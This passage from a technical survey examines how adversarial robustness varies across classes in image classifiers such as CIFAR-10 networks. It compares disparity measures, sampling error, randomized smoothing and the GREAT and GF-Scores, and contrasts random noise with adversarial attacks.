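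The same thing happens with individual images. Tian and colleagues show a cat photograph that keeps its label through all 20 steps of PGD on another network, and present it as a failure of the attack. In a list of the most robust cat images, it could be mistaken for a genuine outlier.

### The first class-by-class measurements

In October 2020, two groups independently reported large differences between classes, and Tian and colleagues followed in 2021. For *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out their questions and methods in a written proposal before running the main experiments. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on the weakest class was about 9 points below the average with standard training and about 30 points below with adversarial training.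 Under attack, the adversarially trained network's average accuracy was 48.8%, and its accuracy on the weakest class was more than 30 points lower.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives figures for all ten classes. The first three columns below are for the paper's PreAct ResNet-18, another convolutional network, and the fourth is for a larger one, WRN-28. The last column is for the WideResNet-32-10 from the previous table, trained by Tian and colleagues. All attacks are 20-step PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255.

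| Class | Standard training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, attacked | WRN-28, attacked | WideResNet-32-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 63.8% |
| Automobile | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 25.3% |
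| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 38.4% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% | 39.1% | 57.4% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

On all three attacked networks, cats, deer, birds and dogs are the four weakest classes and automobiles are the strongest. The pattern persists in newer work. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a ResNet-18 scored 24.2% and 30.9% on its two hardest classes under PGD, against an average of 52.1%.

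The disparity between classes isn't limited to CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Xu and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8.

All of these figures come from PGD attacks, so the true values are probably somewhat lower. A stronger attack is unlikely to close the gap between cats and automobiles, but it could reorder classes that are only a few points apart.

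### What adversarial training changes

On unaltered images, the accuracy gap between automobiles and cats is 9.5 points after standard training and 28.7 after adversarial training. Attacking the adversarially trained network widens its gap to 48.4 points. About three-fifths of that gap therefore exists without an attack, because the network misclassifies many unaltered cat images.

Xu and colleagues split the robust error of a class into its ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes the label. The boundary error is highest for deer, at 54%, compared with 48% for cats and 28% for automobiles. Cats have the lowest robust accuracy because they have the highest ordinary error as well as a high boundary error.

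The early papers seem to disagree about standard training. Xu and colleagues say that networks without adversarial training don't have the problem, whereas Benz and colleagues find differences between classes in both kinds of network. The disagreement is largely about what counts as a difference. In the table, the error rate under standard training is about six times as high for cats (11.3%) as for automobiles (1.8%), but the gap is only 9.5 points. Under attack at 8/255, the standard network has 0% accuracy on every class, which shows only that this radius is too large to reveal differences between classes. The classes may well differ at a smaller radius, as the digits did when ordinarily trained MNIST networks were verified.

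Tian and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on six datasets. The accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest class rose from 1 point to 6 on MNIST, from 10.8 to 52.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 68 to 78 on ImageNet. These figures overstate the effect of training because they compare the accuracy of standard networks on unaltered images with that of adversarially trained networks under attack. In the ResNet-18 columns above, which separate the effect of training from that of the attack, adversarial training alone roughly triples the gap.

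### How much depends on the dataset

If different networks share the same weak classes, the cause probably lies in the images. To check whether they do, Benz and colleagues subtracted each network's average accuracy from its class accuracies and compared the resulting patterns using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns match exactly. The similarity between standard networks of different designs was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) had little effect, with similarities above 0.97. The similarity among five adversarially trained ImageNet networks was above 0.92.

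These comparisons use unaltered images, so they measure shared weaknesses in accuracy more than in robustness. The lowest similarity, 0.64, was between two networks on MNIST, where accuracy is so high that the remaining differences between classes may be mostly chance.

Tian and colleagues found that robustness was lowest for cats and highest for automobiles in all 20 combinations of four training methods and five attacks. The 20 results aren't independent, since they come from the same dataset and only four networks, but they make it unlikely that the pattern is due to one particular attack.

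Tian and colleagues also recorded which wrong classes the network chose. They attacked 1,000 test images of cats on a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the output when the image changes. The network still classified only 262 as cats. It classified 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer and 97 as one of the four vehicle classes. These counts include only one wrong answer per image, so some of the cats classified as dogs could perhaps also have been misclassified as deer.

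Two further experiments suggest that a class's score also depends on the other classes in the training set and on the backgrounds of its images. When Tian and colleagues retrained a network without any dogs, 119 of the 200 cats that the attack had previously turned into dogs kept their label. They also noticed that the most robust cats had plain white backgrounds, so they put a white background behind all 1,000 cats. The number that survived the attack rose from 262 to 403, although accuracy before the attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Cats therefore score low partly because the cat photographs in CIFAR-10 have backgrounds that make them easier to attack.

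### Classes that attract mistakes

Class robust accuracy counts the images that a class loses. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, also count the images it gains by mistake. Their measure is the Class False Positive Score (CFPS):

CFPS(j) = images wrongly assigned to class j / all misclassified images.

The class scores add up to 1, so an even spread across CIFAR-10's ten classes would give each class 0.1. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly distinguishes fairness for an image's original class from fairness for the class an attack moves it into.

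Medi and colleagues examined six adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10. Five are convolutional: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, PreActResNet-18, DenseNet-169 and WideResNet-70-16. The sixth is DINOv2, a foundation model (trained on a very large image collection for use in many tasks). The researchers call a class weak if its accuracy is below the model's average.

On unaltered images, the weak classes were birds, deer and dogs, and the pattern was similar across the models. But these classes had low false positive scores, and airplanes and cats had the highest.

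They then attacked the models with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The models classified fewer deer correctly than any other class, and "cat" was the most common wrong answer. In a second test, on ResNet-50 alone, they used a targeted attack with a radius of only 2/255, which tries to make the model output one chosen label. It succeeded more often when the target was "cat" than when it was "deer".

The paper's formula for class accuracy needs correcting because it also counts images of other classes that the model correctly keeps out of the class. Under that formula, no class could score below the model's overall accuracy, because no class can be involved in more mistakes than the model makes in total. Since Medi and colleagues find classes below the average, they presumably plotted the ordinary measure, the share of each class's images that the model gets right.

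Their results also conflict with the earlier ones, in which cats were the weakest class. Medi and colleagues suggest that cats vary so much in appearance that "cat" has a complicated decision region, which other images can reach from almost anywhere. A simpler possibility is that their models tend to label ambiguous images "cat". The models would then classify more cats correctly but also mistake more other animals for cats, so the class would do well on one measure and poorly on the other. The paper gives most results as plots with few numbers, so it's hard to tell how large this tendency is. Whatever its size, it supports their advice to read the two measures together.

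CFPS is biased slightly downward for weak classes, because a class's own misclassified images count in the denominator but can never count in the numerator. If deer images account for 20% of all mistakes, at most 80% of the mistakes can be images misclassified as deer. Dividing by the mistakes made on other classes would remove this bias.

### Do corruptions single out the same classes?

Corruptions are changes such as blur, fog or sensor noise that aren't designed to fool the model. The usual test set is CIFAR-10-C, a collection of distorted copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. Testing on it doesn't involve searching for changes that fool the model, so a weak search can't make the results too high. But the results don't measure robustness to distortions that the collection leaves out.

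The workshop version of the study by Medi and colleagues plots results under 17 corruptions for the five convolutional networks, but not for DINOv2. The weak classes remained the weakest under corruption, and "cat" still attracted the most mistakes, though the size of the differences varied. So for these adversarially trained networks, much the same classes are weakest under attacks and corruptions.

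Benz and colleagues found less agreement on a ResNet-56 whose 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images suggests standard training. Cats were weakest under attack, but dogs were weakest under most corruptions, and clearly so with frost and pixelation. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy was by far the highest for class 7, which is "frog" in their ordering, but the network also labelled many images of other classes "frog". The high accuracy therefore comes from a general tendency to label noisy images "frog" and doesn't mean that frogs are easy to recognise through noise.

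The studies agree that on CIFAR-10, animal classes other than frog and horse are less robust than vehicle classes. They disagree on which animal class is least robust, and a class's robustness to attacks is not a reliable guide to its robustness to corruptions.

### Vision transformers and CLIP

Nearly all of these measurements come from convolutional networks, but vision transformers and models like CLIP are now common too. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and classifies an image by finding the class description that matches it best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training on those classes.

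Class-level robustness results for models such as DINOv2 and CLIP appear to be scarce. Medi and colleagues include DINOv2, a vision transformer, in only part of their study. Work on CLIP tends to compare results across whole datasets. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) measures clean and robust accuracy on 13 datasets, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests ImageNet and 13 zero-shot datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

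A test sample can also be too small to measure robustness by class. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tests robustness on 1,000 random images from each dataset, which is enough for an average, but on ImageNet is only about one image per class. It remains unclear whether CLIP models are weak on the same classes as convolutional networks. They might not be, because their errors also depend on how the class descriptions are worded.

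### Measures of disparity

With ten classes, a reader can look at every score. With 1,000, researchers need a summary, and they use several:

- Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest class score.
- The worst-10% score is the average of the lowest tenth of classes. On CIFAR-10 this is a single class, on ImageNet it is 100.
- The range is the highest class score minus the lowest.
- The variance is the average squared distance of the class scores from their mean.
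- The normalised standard deviation is the square root of the variance divided by the mean.

These can disagree about the same two networks. Here are two of the networks that Tian and colleagues attacked with PGD, with the last row calculated from their figures:

| Measure | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy | 52.1% | 56.3% |
| Worst class (cat) | 25.3% | 29.4% |
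| Range | 46.3 points | 51.1 points |
| Variance | 224 | 264 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.29 | 0.29 |

TRADES looks less fair by range and variance, fairer by the score of its worst class, and equally fair by the normalised measure. Every class scores higher with TRADES except birds and trucks, which each lose just over a point. The range grows mainly because automobiles gain nine points, rather than because other classes get worse.

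Range and variance can also mislead when a network fails on every image, as standard networks do at 8/255. Both are then 0, which looks like perfect equality. The normalised standard deviation corrects for the average but is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by 0. Worst-class robust accuracy avoids this problem and is usually the most relevant measure for safety, but sampling error affects it heavily.

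### Sampling error and the lowest score

A class score is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the true class robust accuracy is p and the test set has n images of the class, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

At p = 50%, the standard error is 1.6 points with 1,000 test images per class (CIFAR-10), 5 points with 100 (CIFAR-100) and 7 points with 50 (the ImageNet validation set). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for an ImageNet class measured at 50% it runs from 36% to 64%.

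On CIFAR-10, the gap of more than 40 points between cats and automobiles is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps may be. The WRN-28 that Xu and colleagues tested scored 22.8% on cats and 24.5% on deer. That difference of 1.7 points has a standard error of about 1.9, so either class could be the weaker one. Tian and colleagues used only 200 images per class for two of their five attacks. In one of those tests, cats scored 39.5% and both deer and dogs scored 41.0%, a difference of three images.

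The lowest of many scores has a further problem, which is that it is too low on average. The score of the truly weakest class is right on average. The lowest observed score can never be higher than that one, and it is sometimes lower, because another class had an unlucky sample. The more classes there are and the fewer images each has, the stronger the effect. Suppose every class had a true class robust accuracy of exactly 50%:

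| Test set | Classes | Images per class | Standard error | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 5 points | 37% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 50 | 7 points | 27% |

If every ImageNet class had a true score of 50%, chance alone would put the worst class at about 27% and the best at about 73%. The worst-10% score is steadier, but it would still come out at about 38%. The bias shrinks when one class is much weaker than the rest, as with cats on the ResNet-18, because chance then rarely changes which class comes last.

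A simple precaution is to split the test images in two, find the weakest class on one half, and report its score on the other. The second score is an unbiased estimate for that class. However, the first half may not identify the class that is actually weakest, and with ImageNet's 50 images per class, the reported score would use only 25 images.

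## Statistical estimates from random noise and confidence margins

A successful attack proves that an image has a misclassified neighbour but doesn't measure how common such neighbours are. To estimate that, some researchers add random noise to the image many times and count how often the predicted label changes. Others estimate robustness from the network's confidence in its answer, without altering the image. Both approaches are fast enough for large networks, and their results are easy to break down by class. Some of these scores are also claimed to be mathematically proven, which is true for randomized smoothing but not for the GREAT Score.

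### Average-case robustness

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define the average-case robustness of an image x as

p(x) = P( F(x + η) = F(x) ),

where the noise η changes every pixel by an independent random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Han and colleagues' motivating example has two images, each with an adversarial example nearby. Around one image, 99% of the altered versions keep the label, compared with only 1% around the other. A test that checks only whether an adversarial example exists would give both images the same result, even though almost any noise changes the second image's label. Han and colleagues therefore recommend worst-case measures for security, and average-case robustness for debugging a model or exploring a dataset.

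The definition compares the label under noise with the predicted label, not the true one. A misclassified image therefore counts as robust if its wrong label stays the same under noise. Class robust accuracy counts misclassified images as failures, so their scores would have to be set to 0 before comparing the two measures.

Monte Carlo sampling, the obvious method, estimates p(x) by classifying M noisy copies of the image and counting how many keep the label. For convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues found that the estimate settled after about 10,000 copies per image, where the standard error is at most half a percentage point. That is precise enough to compare images whose labels change often, but it can miss rare changes. If noise changes the label in one copy per million, a sample of 10,000 copies has a 99% chance of showing no change.

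Sampling is also slow for a whole dataset. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 50 images took 20 minutes on a graphics card. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take about 66 hours.

### A formula in place of sampling

For a linear classifier with two classes, a formula gives the exact answer without sampling. Let c be the predicted class's lead at x, and u the gradient of that lead. Noise η changes the lead to c + u·η. The term u·η is a weighted sum of independent normal draws, so it is itself normal, with standard deviation σ‖u‖₂. The label survives as long as the lead stays positive, which gives

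p(x) = Φ( c / (σ‖u‖₂) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

When σ = 0.2, an image with a lead of 0.4 and a gradient of length 1 has p = Φ(2), or 97.7%, while an image with a lead of 0.6 and a gradient of length 3 has p = Φ(1), or 84.1%.

The ratio c/‖u‖₂ is also the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which DeepFool uses. For a linear two-class model, p(x) is therefore Φ(ε\*/σ), and average-case robustness ranks images in the same order as critical ε. The two measures can disagree only because real networks are nonlinear and have more than two classes.

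With more classes, the noise may push the image over several boundaries at once, and adding up the separate failure probabilities would count those cases more than once. Suppose each of two wrong classes alone gives p = 97.7%. The combined figure is 97.7% squared, or 95.5%, if the boundaries are at right angles, but stays at 97.7% if they coincide. Han and colleagues handle the overlap with a multivariate normal distribution, whose correlations reflect the angles between the boundaries. The combined probability has no closed form, so a computer must approximate it by sampling, but only in K − 1 dimensions, where K is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 that means 9 dimensions instead of the 3,072 pixel values of an image.

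A real network isn't linear, so the Taylor estimator replaces it with its linear approximation at x, using the leads and gradients there. For two classes and a boundary with quadratic curvature, Han and colleagues bound the error by

constant × σ × λ / ‖u‖₂,

where λ is the largest curvature of the lead. The approximation is best for weak noise and nearly flat boundaries. Their version for more classes multiplies such terms together, which can't be right in general. One perfectly flat boundary would make the whole product zero, even if the other boundaries curve and the estimate is wrong.

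A second estimator, called MMSE for "minimum mean squared error", averages the leads and gradients over a few noisy copies, so that it fits the whole neighbourhood better than the Taylor estimator does. These are the run times for the same 50 images:

| Method | Noisy copies per image | Ordinary processor | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min | 20 min |
| Taylor | none | 8 s | 2 s |
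| MMSE | 5 | 41 s | 6 s |

The paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17 times, but these run times correspond to speed-ups of about 760 and 150 times on an ordinary processor.

Measured against Monte Carlo sampling on the ResNet-18, MMSE was the most accurate estimator and Taylor was nearly as accurate. Errors grew with σ and were smaller for networks trained to have short gradients, which are closer to linear. However, the accuracy tests used 500 noisy copies for MMSE, while the timing tests used five. Han and colleagues report that about five are enough, but with 500, MMSE would lose most of its speed advantage. Neither estimator gives a bound, so the true value for any single image could be higher or lower than the estimate.

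### Fragile images and classes under noise

Han and colleagues used their estimates to look for vulnerable images. In CIFAR-10, the images with the lowest average-case robustness tended to have neutral colours and objects that blended into the background. The images with the highest were bright and had strong contrast. This fits the earlier experiment, in which attacks failed more often on images of cats against a white background.

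Han and colleagues also tested whether the network's own confidence would work as well. Softmax, the usual function for turning logits into class probabilities that add up to 1, was the least accurate estimator of p(x), partly because it gives the same value for every noise level. They then trained a small network to tell images with high average-case robustness from images with low, and it was right 92% of the time. A network trained to separate high from low softmax confidence was right 58% of the time. They take this as evidence that average-case robustness identifies vulnerable images better. But the test measures how easily a network can recognise each ranking from the pixels, not how well each ranking predicts failures under noise, so the direct comparison of estimation errors is stronger evidence.

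The second case study concerns robustness bias, in which a model is more robust for some groups of images than for others. Han and colleagues take the concept from Nanda and colleagues (2021), who estimated the same probabilities by plain sampling. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, frogs were much more robust to noise than airplanes. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, sandals were much more robust than pullovers. The MMSE and Monte Carlo estimates had similar distributions for each class.

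The CIFAR-10 result differs from the results under attack, where airplanes usually did better than frogs. This may be because the classifier, like the ResNet-56 of Benz and colleagues, tended to label noisy images "frog" whatever they showed. Counting the labels that the noisy airplanes receive would test this.

### Randomized smoothing

For a linear two-class model, inverting the formula for p gives the distance to the boundary as σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability that the label stays the same under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A real network's boundary can be much closer. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed that no perturbation smaller than this distance changes the prediction of a different classifier built from the network.

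The smoothed classifier G answers with whichever class the original network F gives most often when random noise is added to the image. If F returns class c for a share p of the noisy copies, and p is above one half, then G returns c for every change δ with

‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25, a p of 90% gives a radius of 0.32, and a p of 99% gives 0.58. The guarantee holds because shifting the image by a small δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. This overlap limits how much the share of copies labelled c can fall. A linear boundary is the worst case, so the formula for a linear boundary gives the radius.

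The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier G, not to F. Suppose F misclassifies a thin sliver of images that begins 0.01 away from x, and the noise lands in that sliver once in 1,000 draws. Then p is 99.9% and G has a certified radius of 0.77, even though F has an adversarial example at 0.01. A class profile of certified radii also describes G, so it applies only if G is the classifier deployed.

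The proof also requires a lower bound on p, not just an estimate. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image. If all get the same label, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the radius would be at most 3.2σ, however robust the classifier is. Because the bound on p is statistical, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a verifier's proof.

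A quick estimate of p can't replace the sampling, because the radius it gives is not guaranteed. For two classes, putting the Taylor estimate into the radius formula gives c/‖u‖₂, which is DeepFool's first estimate of the distance to the boundary.

Shah and colleagues point out that anyone can sort these radii by class, and say that no earlier work had done so with formal measures of disparity. Their method builds on a score that is faster to compute.

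### The GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, use neither noise nor attacks. Let s_k(x) be the network's confidence in class k, which softmax or a similar function scales to lie between 0 and 1. An image of true class c gets the score

g(x) = √(π/2) · max( s_c(x) − highest s_k(x) among wrong classes, 0 ).

If the network gives the correct class a confidence of 0.9 and the next class 0.3, the score is √(π/2) × (0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.75. Li and colleagues interpret the score as a certified radius, which would mean that no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.75 could alter this image's label. Misclassified images get a score of 0.

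The GREAT Score of a model is the average of g over images from a generative model, a program that produces new images resembling its training data. The score is meant to measure robustness over a distribution of images instead of one test set. Li and colleagues used 500 generated images per model. Each image needs only one run through the classifier, which made the method roughly 800 to 2,000 times as fast as AutoAttack. On one of the largest models, it took 0.04 seconds per image, compared with 61 seconds for AutoAttack.

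The method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on commercial systems. Li and colleagues tested six online services that classify faces as male or female. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. BetaFace, for example, scored 0.55 with glasses and 0.97 without. For another service, DeepFace, they checked the scores with an attack that uses only the outputs. Accuracy under attack was 66% with glasses and 89% without, which is consistent with the scores. However, the reference labels came from another classifier's predictions, so that classifier's mistakes may have affected the comparison.

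The score ranks models moderately well. On 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, its rank correlation with RobustBench accuracy was 0.66, where 1 means an identical order. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.90 by tuning a temperature, a number that divides the logits before they are converted to probabilities. They chose the temperature that best matched the distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the improved score, unlike the original, depends on an attack. They also tried four ways of turning logits into confidences and kept the best. Even with the temperature tuned, the correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.90. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how logits are turned into confidences, which is unrelated to where the network's decision boundaries lie.

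### What the GREAT Score certifies

Li and colleagues claim to prove that the GREAT Score is a certified lower bound on the average distance from a generated image to its nearest adversarial example, but their proof doesn't support this. This objection comes from reading the proof, not from a published critique.

The proof starts from the correct fact that if the lead can fall by at most L per unit of ℓ2 distance, the label is safe within a distance of lead/L. A steep network has a large L and so a short safe distance. Finding L is hard, so the proof replaces it with a constant, relying on a second correct fact that is closely related to randomized smoothing. Averaging a function with values between 0 and 1 over standard normal noise gives a function that changes by at most √(2/π) per unit of distance.

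The proof averages over z, the list of random numbers that a generator turns into an image. The second fact therefore limits how fast the average lead changes when z shifts. The proof also applies this limit to an attacker's changes to the pixels of a finished image. This is a problem because the proof never averages over pixels.

A one-pixel example shows the consequence. Let a classifier's confidence in "bright" be

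1 / (1 + exp(−1000 · (x − 0.5))),

and its confidence in "dark" the remainder. For a bright image with x = 0.51, the confidence is 99.995% and the score 1.25. But darkening the pixel by just over 0.01 changes the label. If a generator produced only images with values close to 0.51, the average score would also be 1.25 and the true average distance about 0.01. The claimed bound thus fails both for single images and for the average.

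The same problem appears in the published figures. Dividing all logits by the same positive number changes the confidences but not the predictions or the critical ε. When Li and colleagues recalibrated their scores, the score of the model Ding2020MMA rose from 0.112 to 0.909. With a low enough softmax temperature, every correctly classified image would score close to 1.25. The score therefore can't be a valid certificate for every network, because then no correctly classified image of any model could have an adversarial example within about that distance, and AutoAttack changes the predicted labels of many images at a radius of 0.5.

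Li and colleagues also compared the scores with distances found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, using 20 generated images and one robust model. Every score was below the attack's distance. A valid lower bound would produce this result, but the attack's distance is only an upper bound on critical ε, so a score below it could still exceed critical ε. A test on one robust model also provides little evidence about steeper networks. The safest interpretation is that the GREAT Score is a fast measure of confidence that correlates with robustness among adversarially trained models.

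### The GF-Score and its four measures of disparity

The GF-Score of Shah and colleagues (April 2026) is the class-level version. It averages g over the images of each true class k to give a class score Ω_k. Weighting the class scores by their numbers of images gives back the overall score exactly, as it would for any average. They then summarise the class scores in four ways:

- The Robustness Disparity Index is the range, max Ω_k − min Ω_k.
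- The Normalised Robustness Gini Coefficient is the sum of |Ω_i − Ω_j| over all ordered pairs of classes, divided by 2K² times the mean class score. It is 0 if all classes are equal.
- Worst-Case Class Robustness is the lowest Ω_k.
- The Fairness-Penalised GREAT Score is the mean class score minus λ times the range, with λ = 0.5 in the experiments.

Shah and colleagues applied these estimates to 22 models from RobustBench, 17 for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. "Automobile" had the highest in ten, "horse" in five and "truck" in two. Attacks on other networks produced a very similar pattern, which suggests that the class scores are informative about robustness even though they aren't certificates. The 17 results are not independent, since the models share a dataset and several come from the same research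 group.

The class scores also depend on the temperature. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature at which the scores best match the models' ranking by accuracy on unaltered images, instead of calibrating it with attacks. This change raised the rank correlation with RobustBench from 0.66 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that more accurate models are also more robust, which they acknowledge may not hold across very different designs. The change also raised Ding2020MMA's score from 0.086 to 0.235 and lowered Rebuffi_extra's from 0.465 to 0.330, although neither model's decision boundaries had changed.

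### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models tend to have greater disparity between classes, and that improving overall robustness may make fairness worse. They base this on the range. Here are five of their CIFAR-10 models, before calibration:

| Model | Overall score | Range | Gini coefficient | Lowest class score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
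| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | 0.335 | 0.366 |
| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.271 |
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.465 | 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.283 | 0.298 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

Wu2020 is the fairest of the 17 models when fairness is measured by the range of class scores, mainly because all its scores are small. Its highest class score is 3.4 times its lowest, while the ratio for Augustin_WRN_ext is just under 2.

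The Gini coefficient corrects for the scale of the scores by dividing by their mean. Two classes with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 have a range of 0.2 and a Gini coefficient of 0.1. If both scores halve, the range falls to 0.1 but the Gini coefficient stays the same.

Across the 17 models, the range tends to rise with the overall score, with a rank correlation of about +0.90. The Gini coefficient tends to fall, with a correlation of about −0.81, so higher-scoring models are mostly more equal in relative terms. The signs stay the same if RobustBench accuracy replaces the overall score, with correlations of about +0.60 and −0.67. The paper doesn't report these correlations, but they can be calculated from its full table of results. On ImageNet, the Gini coefficient falls steadily from 0.454 for the least robust of the five models to 0.299 for the most robust.

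The right measure depends on the question. The range shows how much more protection the best class has than the worst, and the Gini coefficient shows how evenly the model's total is shared. The lowest class score is usually higher in models with high overall scores, as with TRADES in the earlier comparison. The data therefore support the claim that absolute gaps widen, but not that greater robustness leaves weak classes worse off.

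The penalised score depends on scale in a similar way. On ImageNet the ranges exceed 1.1, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty is larger than every model's mean score, and all five penalised scores are negative. A different λ could change the order of the models, and the method provides no basis for choosing λ.

Shah and colleagues also provide error bounds. With probability at least 1 − α, every class score is within

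√( π · ln(2K/α) / (4n) )

of its true value, where n is the number of images per class. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes, 1,000 images each and α = 0.05, this is 0.069. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50 images each, the same formula gives about 0.41, a third of the score's whole scale. The bound for the range is twice as large, about 0.82 on ImageNet, whereas an appendix to the paper puts it at roughly 0.35.

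Even the CIFAR-10 bound is too wide to prove which class is weakest. A proof would need a gap of about 0.137 between the two lowest class scores, and the gap is at most 0.118 in all 17 models. But the bound is deliberately conservative. A class score from 1,000 images has a standard error of at most 0.02, so the larger gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. In the low-scoring models, cats and dogs often score less than 0.02 apart, so either class could be the weaker one.

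### The gap between random noise and attacks

Noise and attacks can give completely different impressions of the same model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured both at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255. These are their results for ResNet-18 networks, including one for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Labels kept under uniform noise | Under learned noise | Robust accuracy under PGD, 20 steps |
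|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 88.3% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% | 74.2% | 3.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.2% | 60.2% | 2.8% |

The noise figures are higher than the networks' accuracy on unaltered images (86.4% on CIFAR-10), so they seem to cover only images that the network classified correctly. The true gap may be even larger. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues report 23% accuracy under PGD, but Xu and colleagues had already reduced an ordinarily trained network of similar design to 0% at that radius. Unless the training differed, Wang and colleagues' attack was probably too weak.

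A linear model explains why the gap is so large. Suppose that all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image influence the lead equally strongly. An attack moves each value by ε in the harmful direction, so the effects add up, while uniform noise moves each by a random amount between −ε and ε, so the effects mostly cancel. The attack therefore reduces the lead by √(3 × 3,072), or 96, standard deviations of the change caused by noise. If the attack needs only a tenth of its radius to change the label, noise would have to reduce the lead by 9.6 standard deviations to do the same, which practically never happens. Real gradients are uneven, which lowers the factor, but larger images raise it.

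Drawing more random noise hardly helps to find the failures that attacks find. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with up to 700,000 random changes per image and counted an image as misclassified if any of them changed its label. The failure rate was far below that of the attacks, except at large radii. In the linear model, even the most extreme of 700,000 draws is typically less than five standard deviations from the mean.

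The learned noise in the table is meant as a middle ground. Ordinary noise tests assume a particular distribution, but Wang and colleagues argue that nobody knows the right one in practice. They instead train a generator to produce random changes that cause as many errors as possible. On CIFAR-10, label survival fell to about 95% when the generator used one distribution for all images, and to about 90% when it could adapt to each image and its label.

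In theory, the lowest survival rate over all permitted distributions lies between robust accuracy and the rate for any one of them. If every distribution is allowed, it equals robust accuracy, because the noise can then put all its weight on a single adversarial example. The result therefore depends on which distributions the generator can produce. Training may also fail to find the worst of these, so the measured rate can be too high, as with any attack.

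Rossolini approaches the middle ground from the other side, starting with a successful attack and adding randomness. His method draws normal noise whose centre is shifted by κ in the attack's direction, then scales the result to the attack's size. At κ = 0 the change is purely random, and at very large κ it is the attack itself. He compared several attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images, including his own directional noisy attack, which averages gradients over random changes near the current direction. The results for a ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 radius of 2 include:

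| Attack | Success rate | Errors at κ ≈ 20 | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |
| FGSM | 88.3% | 20.0% | 25 |
| Directional noisy attack | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |

PGD fooled the network on every image, but its directions were the worst guide to errors under partly random changes. The single-step FGSM did better on that measure despite its lower success rate. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that failures are common around an image.

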